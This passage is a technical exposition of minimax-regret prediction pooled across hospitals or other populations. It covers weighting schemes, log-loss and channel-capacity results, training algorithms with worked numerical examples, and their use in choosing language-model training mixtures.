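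If the third point is instead (2, 1), the same two equations give $q_3 = -1.5$, which is not an allowed weight. The best allowed value is zero, so the first two populations get half the weight each and the centre is (2, 0). The regrets are 4, 4 and 1. For a third point at $(2, t)$, the weight is $(t^2-4)/(2t^2)$ when $t$ is above 2 and zero when $t$ is between 0 and 2.

| Third population | Its weight | Centre | Its regret | Largest regret |
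|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 0.28 | (2, 0.83) | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| (2, 4) | 0.375 | (2, 1.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The point (2, 2) lies on the edge of the ball, but the other two points determine the ball without it. This is an exception to Mo and colleagues' claim that the populations with the largest regret are exactly those with positive weight.

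In the invalid solution for (2, 1), the weights 1.25, 1.25 and −1.5 give the coefficients (2, −1.5), at which all three regrets are equal. Mo and colleagues prove that whenever such an equal-regret point exists, the minimax-regret predictor is the point in the hull closest to it, which here is (2, 0). The equal-regret point has a regret of 6.25 in every population, whereas (2, 0) has a regret of at most 4. Minimising the largest regret equalises regrets only among the binding populations, and forcing the others to match can increase regret in every population.

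The centre is unique, but more than one set of weights may produce it. Suppose four populations have coefficients (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the corners of a square. Weights of a quarter each give the centre, (2, 2), and so do weights of one half on either pair of opposite corners. An analyst should check whether other weights give the same predictor before reading the weights as a measure of each hospital's importance.

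### Pooling at the least favourable weights

For fixed weights $q$, the predictor $m_q$ minimises the weighted average risk. Ordinary pooling does the same with the training shares as weights. The minimax-regret predictor is therefore a pooled predictor for a different mix of populations, and Mo and colleagues describe their linear solution as the least-squares fit to that mix.

Once the analyst knows the weights, any software that accepts weighted records can compute the fit. Each record from population $k$ gets weight $q_k/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of records from that population. Suppose the running example has 600, 300 and 100 records from populations 1, 2 and 3. The least favourable weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so a record from population 3 counts six times as much as one from population 1. The 300 records from population 2 get no weight in this fit, but the analyst still needs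 them to establish that population 2's slope lies between the other two.

The least favourable weights describe the mix of populations for which sharing one predictor causes the most regret. They are not a forecast of the future mix, and a network of hospitals might never serve patients in proportions close to these.

### Populations with different covariates

If the covariate distributions differ, there is no longer one distance that applies to every population. For linear predictors, the regret in population $k$ is $(\theta-\beta_k)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_k(\theta-\beta_k)$, where $\Sigma_k$ holds the second moments of that population's covariates. Minimising the weighted average of these regrets gives a matrix-weighted average of the coefficients:

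$$\theta_q = \Bigl(\sum_k q_k\Sigma_k\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_k q_k\Sigma_k\beta_k.$$

The least favourable weights maximise the average regret that remains,

$$\sum_k q_k\,\beta_k^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_k\beta_k \;-\; \Bigl(\sum_k q_k\Sigma_k\beta_k\Bigr)^{\mathsf T}\Bigl(\sum_k q_k\Sigma_k\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_k q_k\Sigma_k\beta_k\Bigr).$$

This is still concave, but the inverse matrix depends on $q$, so the problem is no longer a quadratic programme and generally needs an iterative method.

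Suppose the covariate in population 3 of the running example has a second moment of 4 instead of 1. The regrets of populations 1 and 3 are now $(\theta-1)^2$ and $4(\theta-5)^2$, which are equal at $\theta = 3.67$. The weights are 2/3 on population 1 and 1/3 on population 3. The slope has moved towards population 3's value of 5 even though population 3 has the smaller weight, because its covariate varies more and so each unit of its weight has more influence on the fit.

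With several covariates, the solution can lie outside the convex hull of the coefficients. Suppose two populations have coefficients (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the covariates have variances 1 and 4 in the first population and 4 and 1 in the second. The solution is (1.6, 0.4), which is not on the line between (0, 0) and (2, 2). It has weights of one half and a regret of 3.2 in both populations, while the midpoint (1, 1) has a regret of 5 in both. Each coefficient in the solution is close to its value in the population where its covariate varies more, because an error there adds more to the regret.

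If the model class allows any function of the covariates, the solution is the regression function of the mixture. Its weights on the $m_k$ change with $x$, so a population has more influence on predictions for the kinds of patient that are common there.

### Fitting each population separately and combining

An analyst who wants a predictor for one target population can avoid this complication by measuring every distance on the target's covariates. The regrets then all use the same covariate distribution, so the quadratic programme applies even if the observed populations have different ones. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a two-step procedure.

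In the first step, each population fits its own predictor, with whatever method suits its data. One hospital could use a random forest and another a logistic regression. In the second step, the analyst applies every fitted predictor $\hat m_k$ to the same $n_Q$ covariate records $x_1, \dots, x_{n_Q}$ from the target and computes the average products

$$\hat\Gamma_{kl} = \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{i=1}^{n_Q} \hat m_k(x_i)\,\hat m_l(x_i).$$

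Putting this matrix and its diagonal into the quadratic programme gives the weights $\hat q$, and the final predictor is $\sum_k \hat q_k \hat m_k$. This step uses no outcomes. The hospitals have to share only their fitted predictors, not patient records.

Suppose a new hospital has a sample of four patients, and models from hospitals A, B and C predict their probabilities of death as follows:

| Patient | A | B | C | Combined |
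|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

With predictions in percentage points, the average products are

$$\hat\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 250 & 400 & 475 \\ 400 & 750 & 725 \\ 475 & 725 & 950 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The quadratic programme gives weights of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/8, which produce the last column of the table. The combined predictor has a mean squared distance of 78.1 from each of the three models, which is a root-mean-square distance of about 8.8 percentage points. The baseline-gain predictor with a zero baseline would be hospital A's model, because A's predictions are the closest to zero.

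The same weights apply to every patient. Taking the midpoint between the lowest and highest prediction for each patient instead gives 20, 20, 30 and 30 per cent. The mean squared distances from A, B and C are then 100, 100 and 50, so the largest is higher than before. Regret averages over patients within a population, so a predictor can move closer to one hospital's model for some patients and make up for it on others.

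Zhang and colleagues apply the method to four randomised trials of access to small loans. They use causal forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate treatment effects, to predict how access changes a household's profit. The average estimated effect is \$0.18 in Mongolia, \$27.45 in Mexico, \$53.77 in Bosnia and \$104.20 in Morocco. Only Mongolia and Morocco receive weight. If the effect in each country were constant at its average, these two would each have weight one half and the combined prediction would be about \$52, close to the Bosnian average even though the Bosnian data have no weight. The weights hardly change when the researchers vary the target's covariates. The baseline-gain weights fall almost entirely on Mongolia, where the effects are closest to zero.

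The second step treats the separately fitted models as the true regression functions, so a poor fit at a small hospital can look like a real difference between hospitals and receive weight. Each model must also give sensible predictions for the target's patients, including kinds of patient that its own hospital rarely sees. The combined predictor is a weighted average of the models, so the new hospital has to keep and run every model with a positive weight.

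### Log loss

Analysts often prefer log loss for predicted probabilities. The predictor now returns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every possible outcome, and its loss is $-\log_2 p(Y \mid X)$ bits. The loss is one bit if the predictor gave the outcome that occurs a probability of 0.5, and two bits if it gave 0.25.

Let $p_k(y \mid x)$ be the true probabilities in population $k$. If the model class contains them, no predictor has a lower expected log loss there, so the regret is

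$$\text{Regret}_k(p) = E_k \log_2 \frac{p_k(Y \mid X)}{p(Y \mid X)}.$$

Under log loss, the regret is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The lowest attainable loss is the entropy of the outcome given the covariates, which plays the same role as the noise level under squared error.

The argument for the weights is the same as before. With a common covariate distribution, let $p_q = \sum_k q_k p_k$ be the mixture of the conditional distributions. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p_q$ gives

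$$\sum_k q_k\,\text{Regret}_k(p) = \mathrm{KL}(p_q \,\|\, p) + \sum_k q_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_q),$$

where KL stands for relative entropy averaged over the covariates. The first term is zero when $p = p_q$, and the second is a measure of spread that does not depend on the predictor. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, uses the same identity for sequences of yes-or-no events and attributes it to earlier work by Davisson and Haussler.

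Suppose we pick a population at random with probabilities $q$ and draw a patient from it. The second term, the spread, is the mutual information between the population and the outcome, which is the average number of bits that the outcome reveals about the population to someone who already knows the covariates. Its maximum over $q$ is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the population and whose output is the outcome. The minimax regret therefore equals a channel capacity, a result known as the redundancy-capacity theorem. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) proves a version for learning from data, using the minimax theorem to exchange the minimum and the maximum.

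So the easier it is to tell the populations apart from their outcomes, the larger the minimax regret. An outcome carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information about which of $K$ populations it came from, so the minimax regret is at most $\log_2 K$ bits. For yes-or-no outcomes it is also at most one bit, however many hospitals share the predictor, because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information.

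If the covariate distributions differ, a conditional form of the theorem applies. The best predictor is the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X$ under a mixture of the joint distributions (*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, 2026), so the weights on the $p_k$ vary with $x$, as they do under squared error.

Computing the least favourable weights is harder for log loss than for squared error, because mutual information is not a quadratic function of the weights. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) describes formulas for such weights as generally unobtainable and extends the Arimoto–Blahut algorithm, an iterative method for computing channel capacities.

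### Two coins

We can solve the problem by hand under both losses when there is one yes-or-no outcome and no covariates. In this example, the two populations are a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 and a coin that always lands heads. The predictor must give one probability $f$ of heads for both.

Under squared error, predicting $f$ has regret $(f-0.5)^2$ for the fair coin and $(f-1)^2$ for the coin that always lands heads, so the minimax-regret prediction is 0.75, with a regret of 1/16 for each coin. Minimising the largest squared risk instead gives 0.5. The fair coin's risk, $(f-0.5)^2 + 0.25$, is lowest at $f = 0.5$, where both coins have risk 0.25, so any other prediction would raise the maximum. At 0.5, the regret for the coin that always lands heads is 1/4, four times the minimax regret.

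Agarwal and Zhang use a version of this example with a coin for every probability between 0.5 and 1. The answers are the same, because the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range. They note that the worst-risk prediction has the smaller regret for coins with probabilities below 0.625.

Under log loss, the regret for the fair coin is $-1 - \tfrac12\log_2 f - \tfrac12\log_2(1-f)$, and the regret for the other coin is $-\log_2 f$. The two regrets are equal when $f/(1-f) = 4$, so the minimax-regret prediction is 0.8. Its regret is $\log_2 1.25$, or 0.322 bits, for both coins.

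| Prediction | Squared-error regret, fair coin | Squared-error regret, certain coin | Log-loss regret, fair coin | Log-loss regret, certain coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.208 | 0.415 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Both minimax-regret predictions are weighted averages of 0.5 and 1. Squared error gives the coins equal weight, while log loss gives 0.4 to the fair coin and 0.6 to the certain one. Log loss penalises doubt about an outcome that is certain more heavily, so its prediction is closer to 1.

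The choice of loss matters much less for moderate probabilities. If two populations have probabilities $a < b$ for the same kind of patient, and this is the only kind, equating the log-loss regrets gives

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{h(a) - h(b)}{b - a}, \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

For the Ontario hospitals, with probabilities of 0.168 and 0.290, log loss gives a prediction of 0.227 and squared error gives 0.229. For a rarer outcome, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, log loss gives 0.039 and squared error gives 0.0505.

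A little data from the target can lower the minimax regret. Suppose the predictor can use one earlier toss of the same coin. After tails, the coin must be the fair one, so the best prediction is 0.5. After heads, the minimax-regret prediction is 0.848. The minimax regret falls from 0.322 to 0.238 bits. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) covers problems like this, in which the predictor uses a sample before it predicts. The minimax regret is then the largest conditional mutual information, and the best predictor is a mixture whose weights depend on the sample. A new hospital with a few recorded outcomes could use them in the same way.

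### Other losses that lead to averages of means

Zhang and colleagues show that squared error and log loss for yes-or-no outcomes belong to a wider family with the same structure. The losses in this family have the form

$$\psi(f(x)) - y f(x),$$

where $\psi$ is a strictly convex function and $f(x)$ is a score that determines the predicted mean. With $\psi(f) = f^2/2$, the loss is half the squared error, apart from a term that does not involve the predictor. With $\psi(f) = \log(1+e^f)$, it is the loss used in logistic regression, where the score is the log-odds. Because the response enters only through the product $y f(x)$, the expected loss depends on a population's responses only through their mean.

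The regret is then a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. If the true mean is $m$ and the predicted mean is $\mu$, the regret at one covariate value is

$$\phi(m) - \phi(\mu) - \phi'(\mu)(m - \mu),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function determined by $\psi$. For squared error $\phi(\mu) = \mu^2/2$, and the gap is $(m-\mu)^2/2$. For logistic regression, $\phi$ is the negative of the entropy $h$, and the gap is the relative entropy in natural units.

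For every loss in the family, the minimax-regret prediction is the weighted average of the means, $\sum_k q_k m_k(x)$. The least favourable weights maximise

$$E\Bigl[\sum_k q_k\,\phi(m_k(X)) - \phi\Bigl(\sum_k q_k\,m_k(X)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

and only populations with the largest regret receive positive weight. The choice of loss changes $\phi$, and therefore the weights, but the solution is still an average of means. The proof in the paper's appendix has a sign error: the term that measures the distance from a predictor to the weighted average should have a plus sign, as in the identities above. The theorem's stated conditions also require the function corresponding to $\phi$ to be finite everywhere, which is not true for logistic regression. The argument still works there, because an average of probabilities is always a probability.

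The analyst must average the predicted means, not scores such as log-odds. In the two-coin example, the certain coin has infinite log-odds, so averaging log-odds with any positive weight on that coin would give a prediction of 1 and infinite regret for the fair coin.

*Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) extends the redundancy-capacity theorem from relative entropy to Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy as a limiting case.

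For losses outside these families, knowing the least favourable weights may not be enough to find the predictor. An example is absolute error when the response is always 0 in one population and always 1 in the other. A prediction $f$ between 0 and 1 has regrets $f$ and $1-f$, so the minimax-regret prediction is 0.5. Equal weights are least favourable, but at those weights every prediction between 0 and 1 has the same average loss. Pooling at these weights could therefore return 0 or 1, and the largest regret of either is 1, twice the minimax regret.

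The model class can also rule out the exact solution. A weighted average of linear models is another linear model, but a weighted average of logistic regressions is usually not a logistic regression. For example, if the probability of death rises steeply around age 60 in one hospital and around age 80 in another, the equally weighted average of the two curves is nearly flat at about one half between those ages. No logistic regression that is linear in age has this shape. An analyst who needs a single logistic regression, perhaps because doctors must be able to read its coefficients, has to minimise the largest regret directly over logistic regressions.

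## Training the predictor when there is no closed form

An analyst who needs a single logistic regression, small decision tree or neural network usually has to search for the minimax-regret predictor numerically. Most methods share one procedure:

1. Fit a separate reference predictor to each population, from the same model class as the shared predictor.
2. Record the average loss $r_k$ of each reference predictor in its own population.
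3. Train one shared predictor to minimise $\max_k \{\hat R_k(f) - r_k\}$, where $\hat R_k(f)$ is its average loss on the records from population $k$.

The third step uses only the numbers $r_k$, so the analyst can discard the reference predictors once their losses are known.

Ordinary gradient descent works badly for the third step. In the running example, the regret of population $k$ has gradient $2(\theta - \beta_k)$. At the pooled slope of 1.7, population 3 has the largest regret, with gradient −6.6. A step of half the gradient moves the slope to 5, where population 1 has the largest regret. The next step moves it to 1, and it then alternates between 5 and 1. Smaller steps shorten the jumps, but the slope still crosses back and forth over 3, because the gradients of populations 1 and 3 there are 4 and −4, and only a weighted combination of them is zero.

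### Reweighting and refitting

Agarwal and Zhang treat the problem as a game in which one player picks mixture weights and the other picks a predictor. For labelled populations, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every population the same weight, $q_k = 1/K$.
2. Fit a predictor $f_t$ that minimises the weighted average loss $\sum_k q_k \hat R_k(f)$.
3. Compute the regret of $f_t$ in each population, using the recorded reference losses.
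4. Multiply each weight by an exponential of that population's regret, $q_k \leftarrow q_k \exp\{\eta(\hat R_k(f_t) - r_k)\}$, rescale the weights to sum to one, and return to step 2.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. With $\eta = 0.1$ and enough data to ignore sampling error, the first three rounds of the running example are:

| Round | Weights on populations 1, 2 and 3 | Fitted slope | Regrets |
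|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.78, 0.44, 5.44 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.26, 0.42 | 2.94 | 3.77, 0.89, 4.24 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.46 | 3.05 | 4.19, 1.10, 3.81 |

Population 3 has the largest regret in round 1, so its weight grows and the slope moves towards 5. By round 3 the slope has gone slightly past 3. Population 1 then has the largest regret, and its weight grows fastest in the next round. The weight on population 2 falls in every round and approaches zero.

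Each round also gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. The lower bound is the lowest average regret for that round's weights, as shown earlier, and the upper bound is the largest regret of that round's predictor. In round 3 the bounds are 3.40 and 4.19. The analyst can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

Agarwal and Zhang also bound the error in advance. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and let $B$ be the largest weight that any record can receive. After $T$ rounds with $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/(B^2T)}$, the excess over the minimax regret is at most

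$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}.$$

With labelled populations, each regret is an average within one population and stays between 0 and 1, so the same argument works with $B = 1$. For 100 populations, reaching an error of 0.01 takes up to 184,000 rounds. The limit for ten populations is half that, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of populations. The work in each round, however, grows in proportion to the number of populations. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds for $n$ records, which makes this error no larger than the sampling error. For 1,000 records that is a million refits, so it is better to monitor the gap.

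The bound applies to the whole collection of fitted predictors. If the analyst picks one of them at random for each new case, the expected regret in every population is within the bound. With a convex loss, averaging their predictions does at least as well. For linear models, the analyst only needs to average the coefficients. The three slopes in the table average 2.89, and the predictor with that slope has a largest regret of 4.47. For neural networks, averaging predictions would require storing and running every network from every round.

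Agarwal and Zhang also claim in their proposition that at least one of the fitted predictors meets the bound on its own, which is not true in general. The proposition averages each round's largest regret, but the theory of such games only bounds the largest of the populations' average regrets, which can be much smaller. In the earlier example with absolute error, the response is always 0 in one population and always 1 in the other. At equal weights, every prediction from 0 to 1 has the same weighted loss, so the software may return 0. The weights then shift towards the second population and the next fit returns 1, which makes the weights equal again. Every fitted predictor has a largest regret of 1, while the average of the predictions 0 and 1 is 0.5, the minimax-regret prediction.

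Squared error allows a better guarantee for a single predictor when the populations share a covariate distribution and the class contains the weighted averages. If the bound equals $\varepsilon$, the weighted average regret in at least one round is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret $R^*$. That round's predictor is then within a distance $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret predictor, so its largest regret is at most $(\sqrt{R^*} + \sqrt\varepsilon)^2$.

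### A gradient method for smooth convex losses

Mo and colleagues avoid refitting the predictor in every round. Write $Q_k$ for the regret of population $k$ at the current coefficients, $g_k$ for its gradient, and $L$ for an upper bound on the curvature of the losses. If the coefficients change by $u$, the new regret is at most

$$Q_k + g_k^{\mathsf T}u + \tfrac{L}{2}\|u\|^2.$$

The algorithm chooses the $u$ that makes the largest of these $K$ bounds as small as possible:

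1. Fit the reference predictors and record their losses.
2. Compute every $Q_k$ and $g_k$ at the current coefficients.
3. Form the $K \times K$ matrix of inner products between the gradients.
4. Find the mixture weights $\gamma$ that maximise $\sum_k \gamma_k Q_k - \frac{1}{2L}\bigl\|\sum_k \gamma_k g_k\bigr\|^2$.
5. Change the coefficients by $-\frac1L\sum_k \gamma_k g_k$, and return to step 2.

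Step 4 is a quadratic programme in the $K$ weights. After the last iteration, the algorithm solves it once more to estimate the least favourable weights.

At the starting point, the pooled slope of 1.7, the regrets are 0.49, 0.09 and 10.89, the gradients are 1.4, −0.6 and −6.6, and $L = 2$. The quadratic programme puts half the weight on population 1 and half on population 3. The combined gradient is −2.6, so the slope increases by 1.3 and reaches 3 in one step.

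It takes one step here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In general, let $\mu$ be the smallest curvature. Mo and colleagues prove that each iteration multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the solution by

$$\frac{L-\mu}{L+\mu}.$$

If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, the algorithm needs 69 iterations to reduce this bound by a factor of a million. If $L$ is a thousand times $\mu$, it needs about 6,900. Putting the covariates on similar scales can therefore save a lot of computation.

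This rate is much better than the $1/\sqrt T$ of the reweighting game, but it requires smooth losses whose curvature stays above a positive constant. For convex losses that violate the curvature condition, such as the logistic loss, Mo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. The reweighting game needs only software that can fit weighted data.

### Avoiding the reference fits

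With $K$ populations, the analyst needs $K$ reference fits. Each uses one population's records, so hospitals can run them in parallel. The fits need little computation for linear or logistic regression, but for large neural networks they can take longer than training the shared model. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Training the shared network took about 5 hours, and the four reference networks took another 7.5 hours.

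Hastings and colleagues proposed an objective that measures regret under squared error without any references. For a predictor $h$, a second function $f$ looks for a pattern in the prediction errors:

$$\max_f \; E_k\bigl[2(Y - h(X))f(X) - f(X)^2\bigr].$$

The response $Y$ appears only in a product with a function of $X$, so we can replace it with its mean $m_k(X)$. Completing the square then gives

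$$E_k\bigl(m_k(X) - h(X)\bigr)^2 - \min_f E_k\bigl(m_k(X) - h(X) - f(X)\bigr)^2.$$

If $f$ ranges over all differences $g - h$ between a predictor $g$ in the class and the current predictor $h$, the second term is the smallest error that any $g$ can reach. The expression is therefore the regret of $h$, and the noise cancels. In the running example, with $h(x) = 3x$ in population 3 and $f(x) = \phi x$, the objective is $4\phi - \phi^2$. Its maximum, 4 at $\phi = 2$, is the regret of slope 3 in population 3.

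The paper calls this the adversarial-moment method because statisticians call the product of an error and a test function a moment. The method replaces each reference fit with a search for $f$. For general convex classes, the theory still requires a separate search for each population in every round. For linear models, the best $f$ has a formula. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues trained one extra network for all the populations, with the population's label as an input. This roughly doubled the time for each batch of photographs but removed the reference fits, and the total time fell from 12.5 hours to 7.5.

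The CelebA experiment had four groups, defined by gender and hair colour (blond or dark). Regret here is the accuracy, in percentage points, that the predictor loses relative to each group's reference network. In a second version of the data, the researchers replaced the labels of half the dark-haired people with labels chosen by coin toss.

| Method | Largest regret, original labels | Largest regret, noisy labels | Average accuracy, original labels | Average accuracy, noisy labels |
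|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 | 92.4% | 73.2% |
| Minimax regret with references | 10.0 | 10.0 | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarial moments | 13.3 | 10.0 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

With noisy labels, group DRO concentrated on the dark-haired groups and lost 28.9 points on blond men. Both regret methods avoided this. The adversarial-moment method saved time but had the lowest average accuracy in both versions. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Newer methods for random forests and neural networks have kept the reference losses.

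### Random forests

A regression tree divides the covariate space into regions, called leaves, and predicts one value in each. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. In ordinary training, a leaf's value is the mean response of the records in it, and changing one leaf's value does not affect the best value for another. Minimising the largest regret links the leaves, because a population's large error in one leaf can be offset by smaller errors in others.

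Freni and colleagues grow the trees in the usual way and then choose all the leaf values of each tree again. Let $\theta_{\text{leaf}(i)}$ be the value in the leaf that contains record $i$. The new values solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\bigl(y_i - \theta_{\text{leaf}(i)}\bigr)^2 \le z + r_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

Setting $r_k = 0$ gives the worst-risk version. Both versions are second-order cone programmes, which are convex problems that standard solvers handle. If a leaf contains no records from a binding population, many values may be equally good for that leaf, and the method then stays close to the ordinary forest's value.

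Freni and colleagues compared this with refitting leaf values while the trees were still growing. They simulated 1,000 records from three populations. The single covariate was uniform between −4 and 4, and the response followed two straight lines that met at zero, with different slopes in each population. They trained the forests to minimise the largest risk. However, all three populations had a noise variance of 0.25, so the largest regret is simply the largest risk minus 0.25. Averages over 20 repetitions were:

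| Forest | Largest risk | Average risk | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaf values refitted afterwards | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Two new leaves refitted at each split | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| All leaves refitted at each split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Best possible for the largest risk | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

Refitting afterwards gets almost all of the benefit in about a fortieth of the time the most thorough method takes. Weighting the trees unequally did not improve on refitting, partly because the researchers had to set aside 30 per cent of the records to choose the weights.

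In further simulations with five covariates and two to eight populations, the refitted forest performed about as well as a weighted average of separate forests when the covariate distributions were equal, and better when those distributions differed. This agrees with the theory, since fixed weights are no longer optimal when the distributions differ. When all the populations were identical, the refitted forest matched an ordinary one. Freni and colleagues report similar patterns for regret.

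They also tested the method on house prices in the 25 largest Californian counties, training on 20 counties and predicting the other five. The refitted forest had a lower largest risk than the ordinary forest in four of the five splits. The biggest improvement was from 0.765 to 0.586, and in the remaining split the largest risk rose from 0.525 to 0.653. The refitting again minimised the largest risk rather than the largest regret, and noise may well differ between counties, so these results are weaker evidence about regret.

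### Errors in the reference losses

A reference network that stops training too early has too high a loss, which hides part of the shared predictor's regret. An overfitted one may have almost no loss on its training records, which makes the shared predictor look worse than it is. Let $\delta_k$ be the error in $r_k$, and let $s$ be the largest of these errors minus the smallest. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* points out that only this spread matters. Adding the same amount to every reference loss changes every apparent regret equally, so the best predictor stays the same. If the shared training is exact, the true largest regret is at most $R^* + s$.

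Suppose the reference for population 3 in the running example stops at a slope of 3, so its recorded loss is 5 instead of 1. The apparent regrets of populations 1 and 3 are equal when $(\theta-1)^2 = (\theta-5)^2 - 4$. This gives a shared slope of 2.5 and raises population 3's true regret from 4 to 6.25. If instead every reference network memorises its records, all the reference losses are zero, so the procedure minimises the worst risk and gives a slope of 2.

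Scoring each reference on records it was not trained on avoids the second problem. The November 2026 method in the same paper does this with nested cross-validation. It splits each group's patients into five parts and holds out one part at a time. It compares 14 candidate models, including a constant prediction and simple neural networks, using a three-way split of the other four parts. It then refits the best candidate on all four parts and scores it on the held-out one. The reference loss is the average score over the five held-out parts, minus a margin for uncertainty. This takes up to 215 small fits for each group. The procedure would take a lot of compute for large networks, and for its breast-exam images the paper used one that takes less, with no inner split and no margin.

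### Groups with different medical tests

The 2026 method trains the partly shared network described earlier, with a separate first stage for each group. It alternates between gradient steps on the network and exponential updates of the group weights. For each outcome, it also learns an anchor, a point in the shared feature space, and moves the features of patients with that outcome towards it in every group. The anchors are meant to help groups learn from each other even when they have no tests in common.

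On the breast-exam records, three other methods designed for patients with different tests had largest group losses of 2.44 to 3.69, compared with 1.05 for this network. To find the source of this gain, the researchers trained the same network with different objectives. The table gives the largest excess loss over the references or, for the synthetic data, over the known lowest loss.

| Data | Average loss | Worst loss | Excess loss | Excess loss with anchors |
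|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast exams, six groups | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 | 0.240 |
| Heart disease, four hospitals | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 | 0.206 |
| Health survey, three groups | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 | 0.280 |
| Synthetic, one shared test | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic, no shared tests | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.116 |

On the breast exams, most of the improvement came from giving more weight to badly served groups. Basing the weights on the excess loss rather than the loss made little difference, and the anchors made the result worse.

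Training on the excess loss helped most on the synthetic data. In the version with a shared test, the groups had 4,000, 1,000, 250 and 100 patients and lowest attainable losses of 1.01, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.15. The largest group was almost unpredictable, so training on the worst loss kept prioritising it even though its regret was already only 0.02, and left the smallest group with a regret of 0.51. Training on the excess loss lowered the largest regret to 0.39. In another version, the smallest group had 30 patients and the highest loss, so both objectives favoured it and the largest regrets were similar, at 0.67 and 0.65.

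On the heart-disease data, by contrast, training on the excess loss did clearly worse than training on the worst loss. The paper attributes this to the unreliable reference losses of the smallest hospitals, such as the Swiss one discussed earlier. But the excess loss on the test patients depends on the same references, so errors in them cannot be the whole explanation. Giving so much weight to a few patients probably also led the network to overfit them.

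### Other problems with neural networks

A large network can fit every training record almost perfectly. Every training loss is then near zero, the populations look equally well served, and changing their weights has almost no effect on the network. It may still predict badly for new patients from a small population. Researchers therefore limit how closely the network can fit by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used a strong penalty. With it, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 23.5 per cent under ordinary training to 84.1 per cent on the waterbird photographs described earlier, and from 39.2 to 85.7 per cent on CelebA. They did not train for regret, but a regret method also sets its weights from differences between training losses.

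Neural networks also break the assumptions behind the error bounds. Agarwal and Zhang's bound requires the best predictor for the current population weights in every round. Training a network to completion each time would be too slow, so researchers take a few gradient steps between weight updates. Jeong and colleagues note that the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate for group DRO assumes a convex problem, which neural-network training is not. Researchers also generally keep one network instead of an average. Hastings and colleagues, for example, selected the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data.

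The weights can become unstable if the step size is too large. With $\eta = 1$ instead of 0.1, the first four slopes in the running example are 2.67, 4.72, 1.00 and 4.97. Near the solution, the weights settle only if $\eta$ is below 0.25. Training a network adds random variation, because each update uses a small batch that may include few patients from a small group. The November 2026 method smooths the losses with a running average and updates the weights only about once every 50 steps. Even then, the best step size was 2 on the breast exams and 0.1 on the heart-disease data, so the analyst has to tune it for each problem.

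### Choosing the training text for a language model

DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) was an early large-scale use of worst-case excess loss. The populations are sources of text, such as encyclopaedias, web pages and computer code, and the method chooses how much of each to use when training a language model. It first trains a small reference model on a default mix. It then trains a second small model, giving more weight to sources where the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's. These weights, averaged over training, become the sampling proportions for a much larger model.

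Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mix for one with 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of texts, the new mix raised average accuracy on later tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mix. The large model also reached the default version's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

DoReMi measures excess loss against a single reference model for all the sources, so its criterion is closer to the gain over a fixed baseline, in this case a pooled predictor, than to regret. As shown earlier, that criterion can return the baseline itself, and it could do so here if the reference model had the lowest possible average loss on the default mix. Excess loss therefore seems to be useful because training is incomplete, so it shows the sources on which a model can still improve the most.

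Later evidence was less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for choosing text mixtures, including DoReMi. None consistently beat sampling every source equally at producing models that predicted new text well, on average over sources. Worst-case methods are not designed to improve this average, but most developers of language models want a mixture that does.

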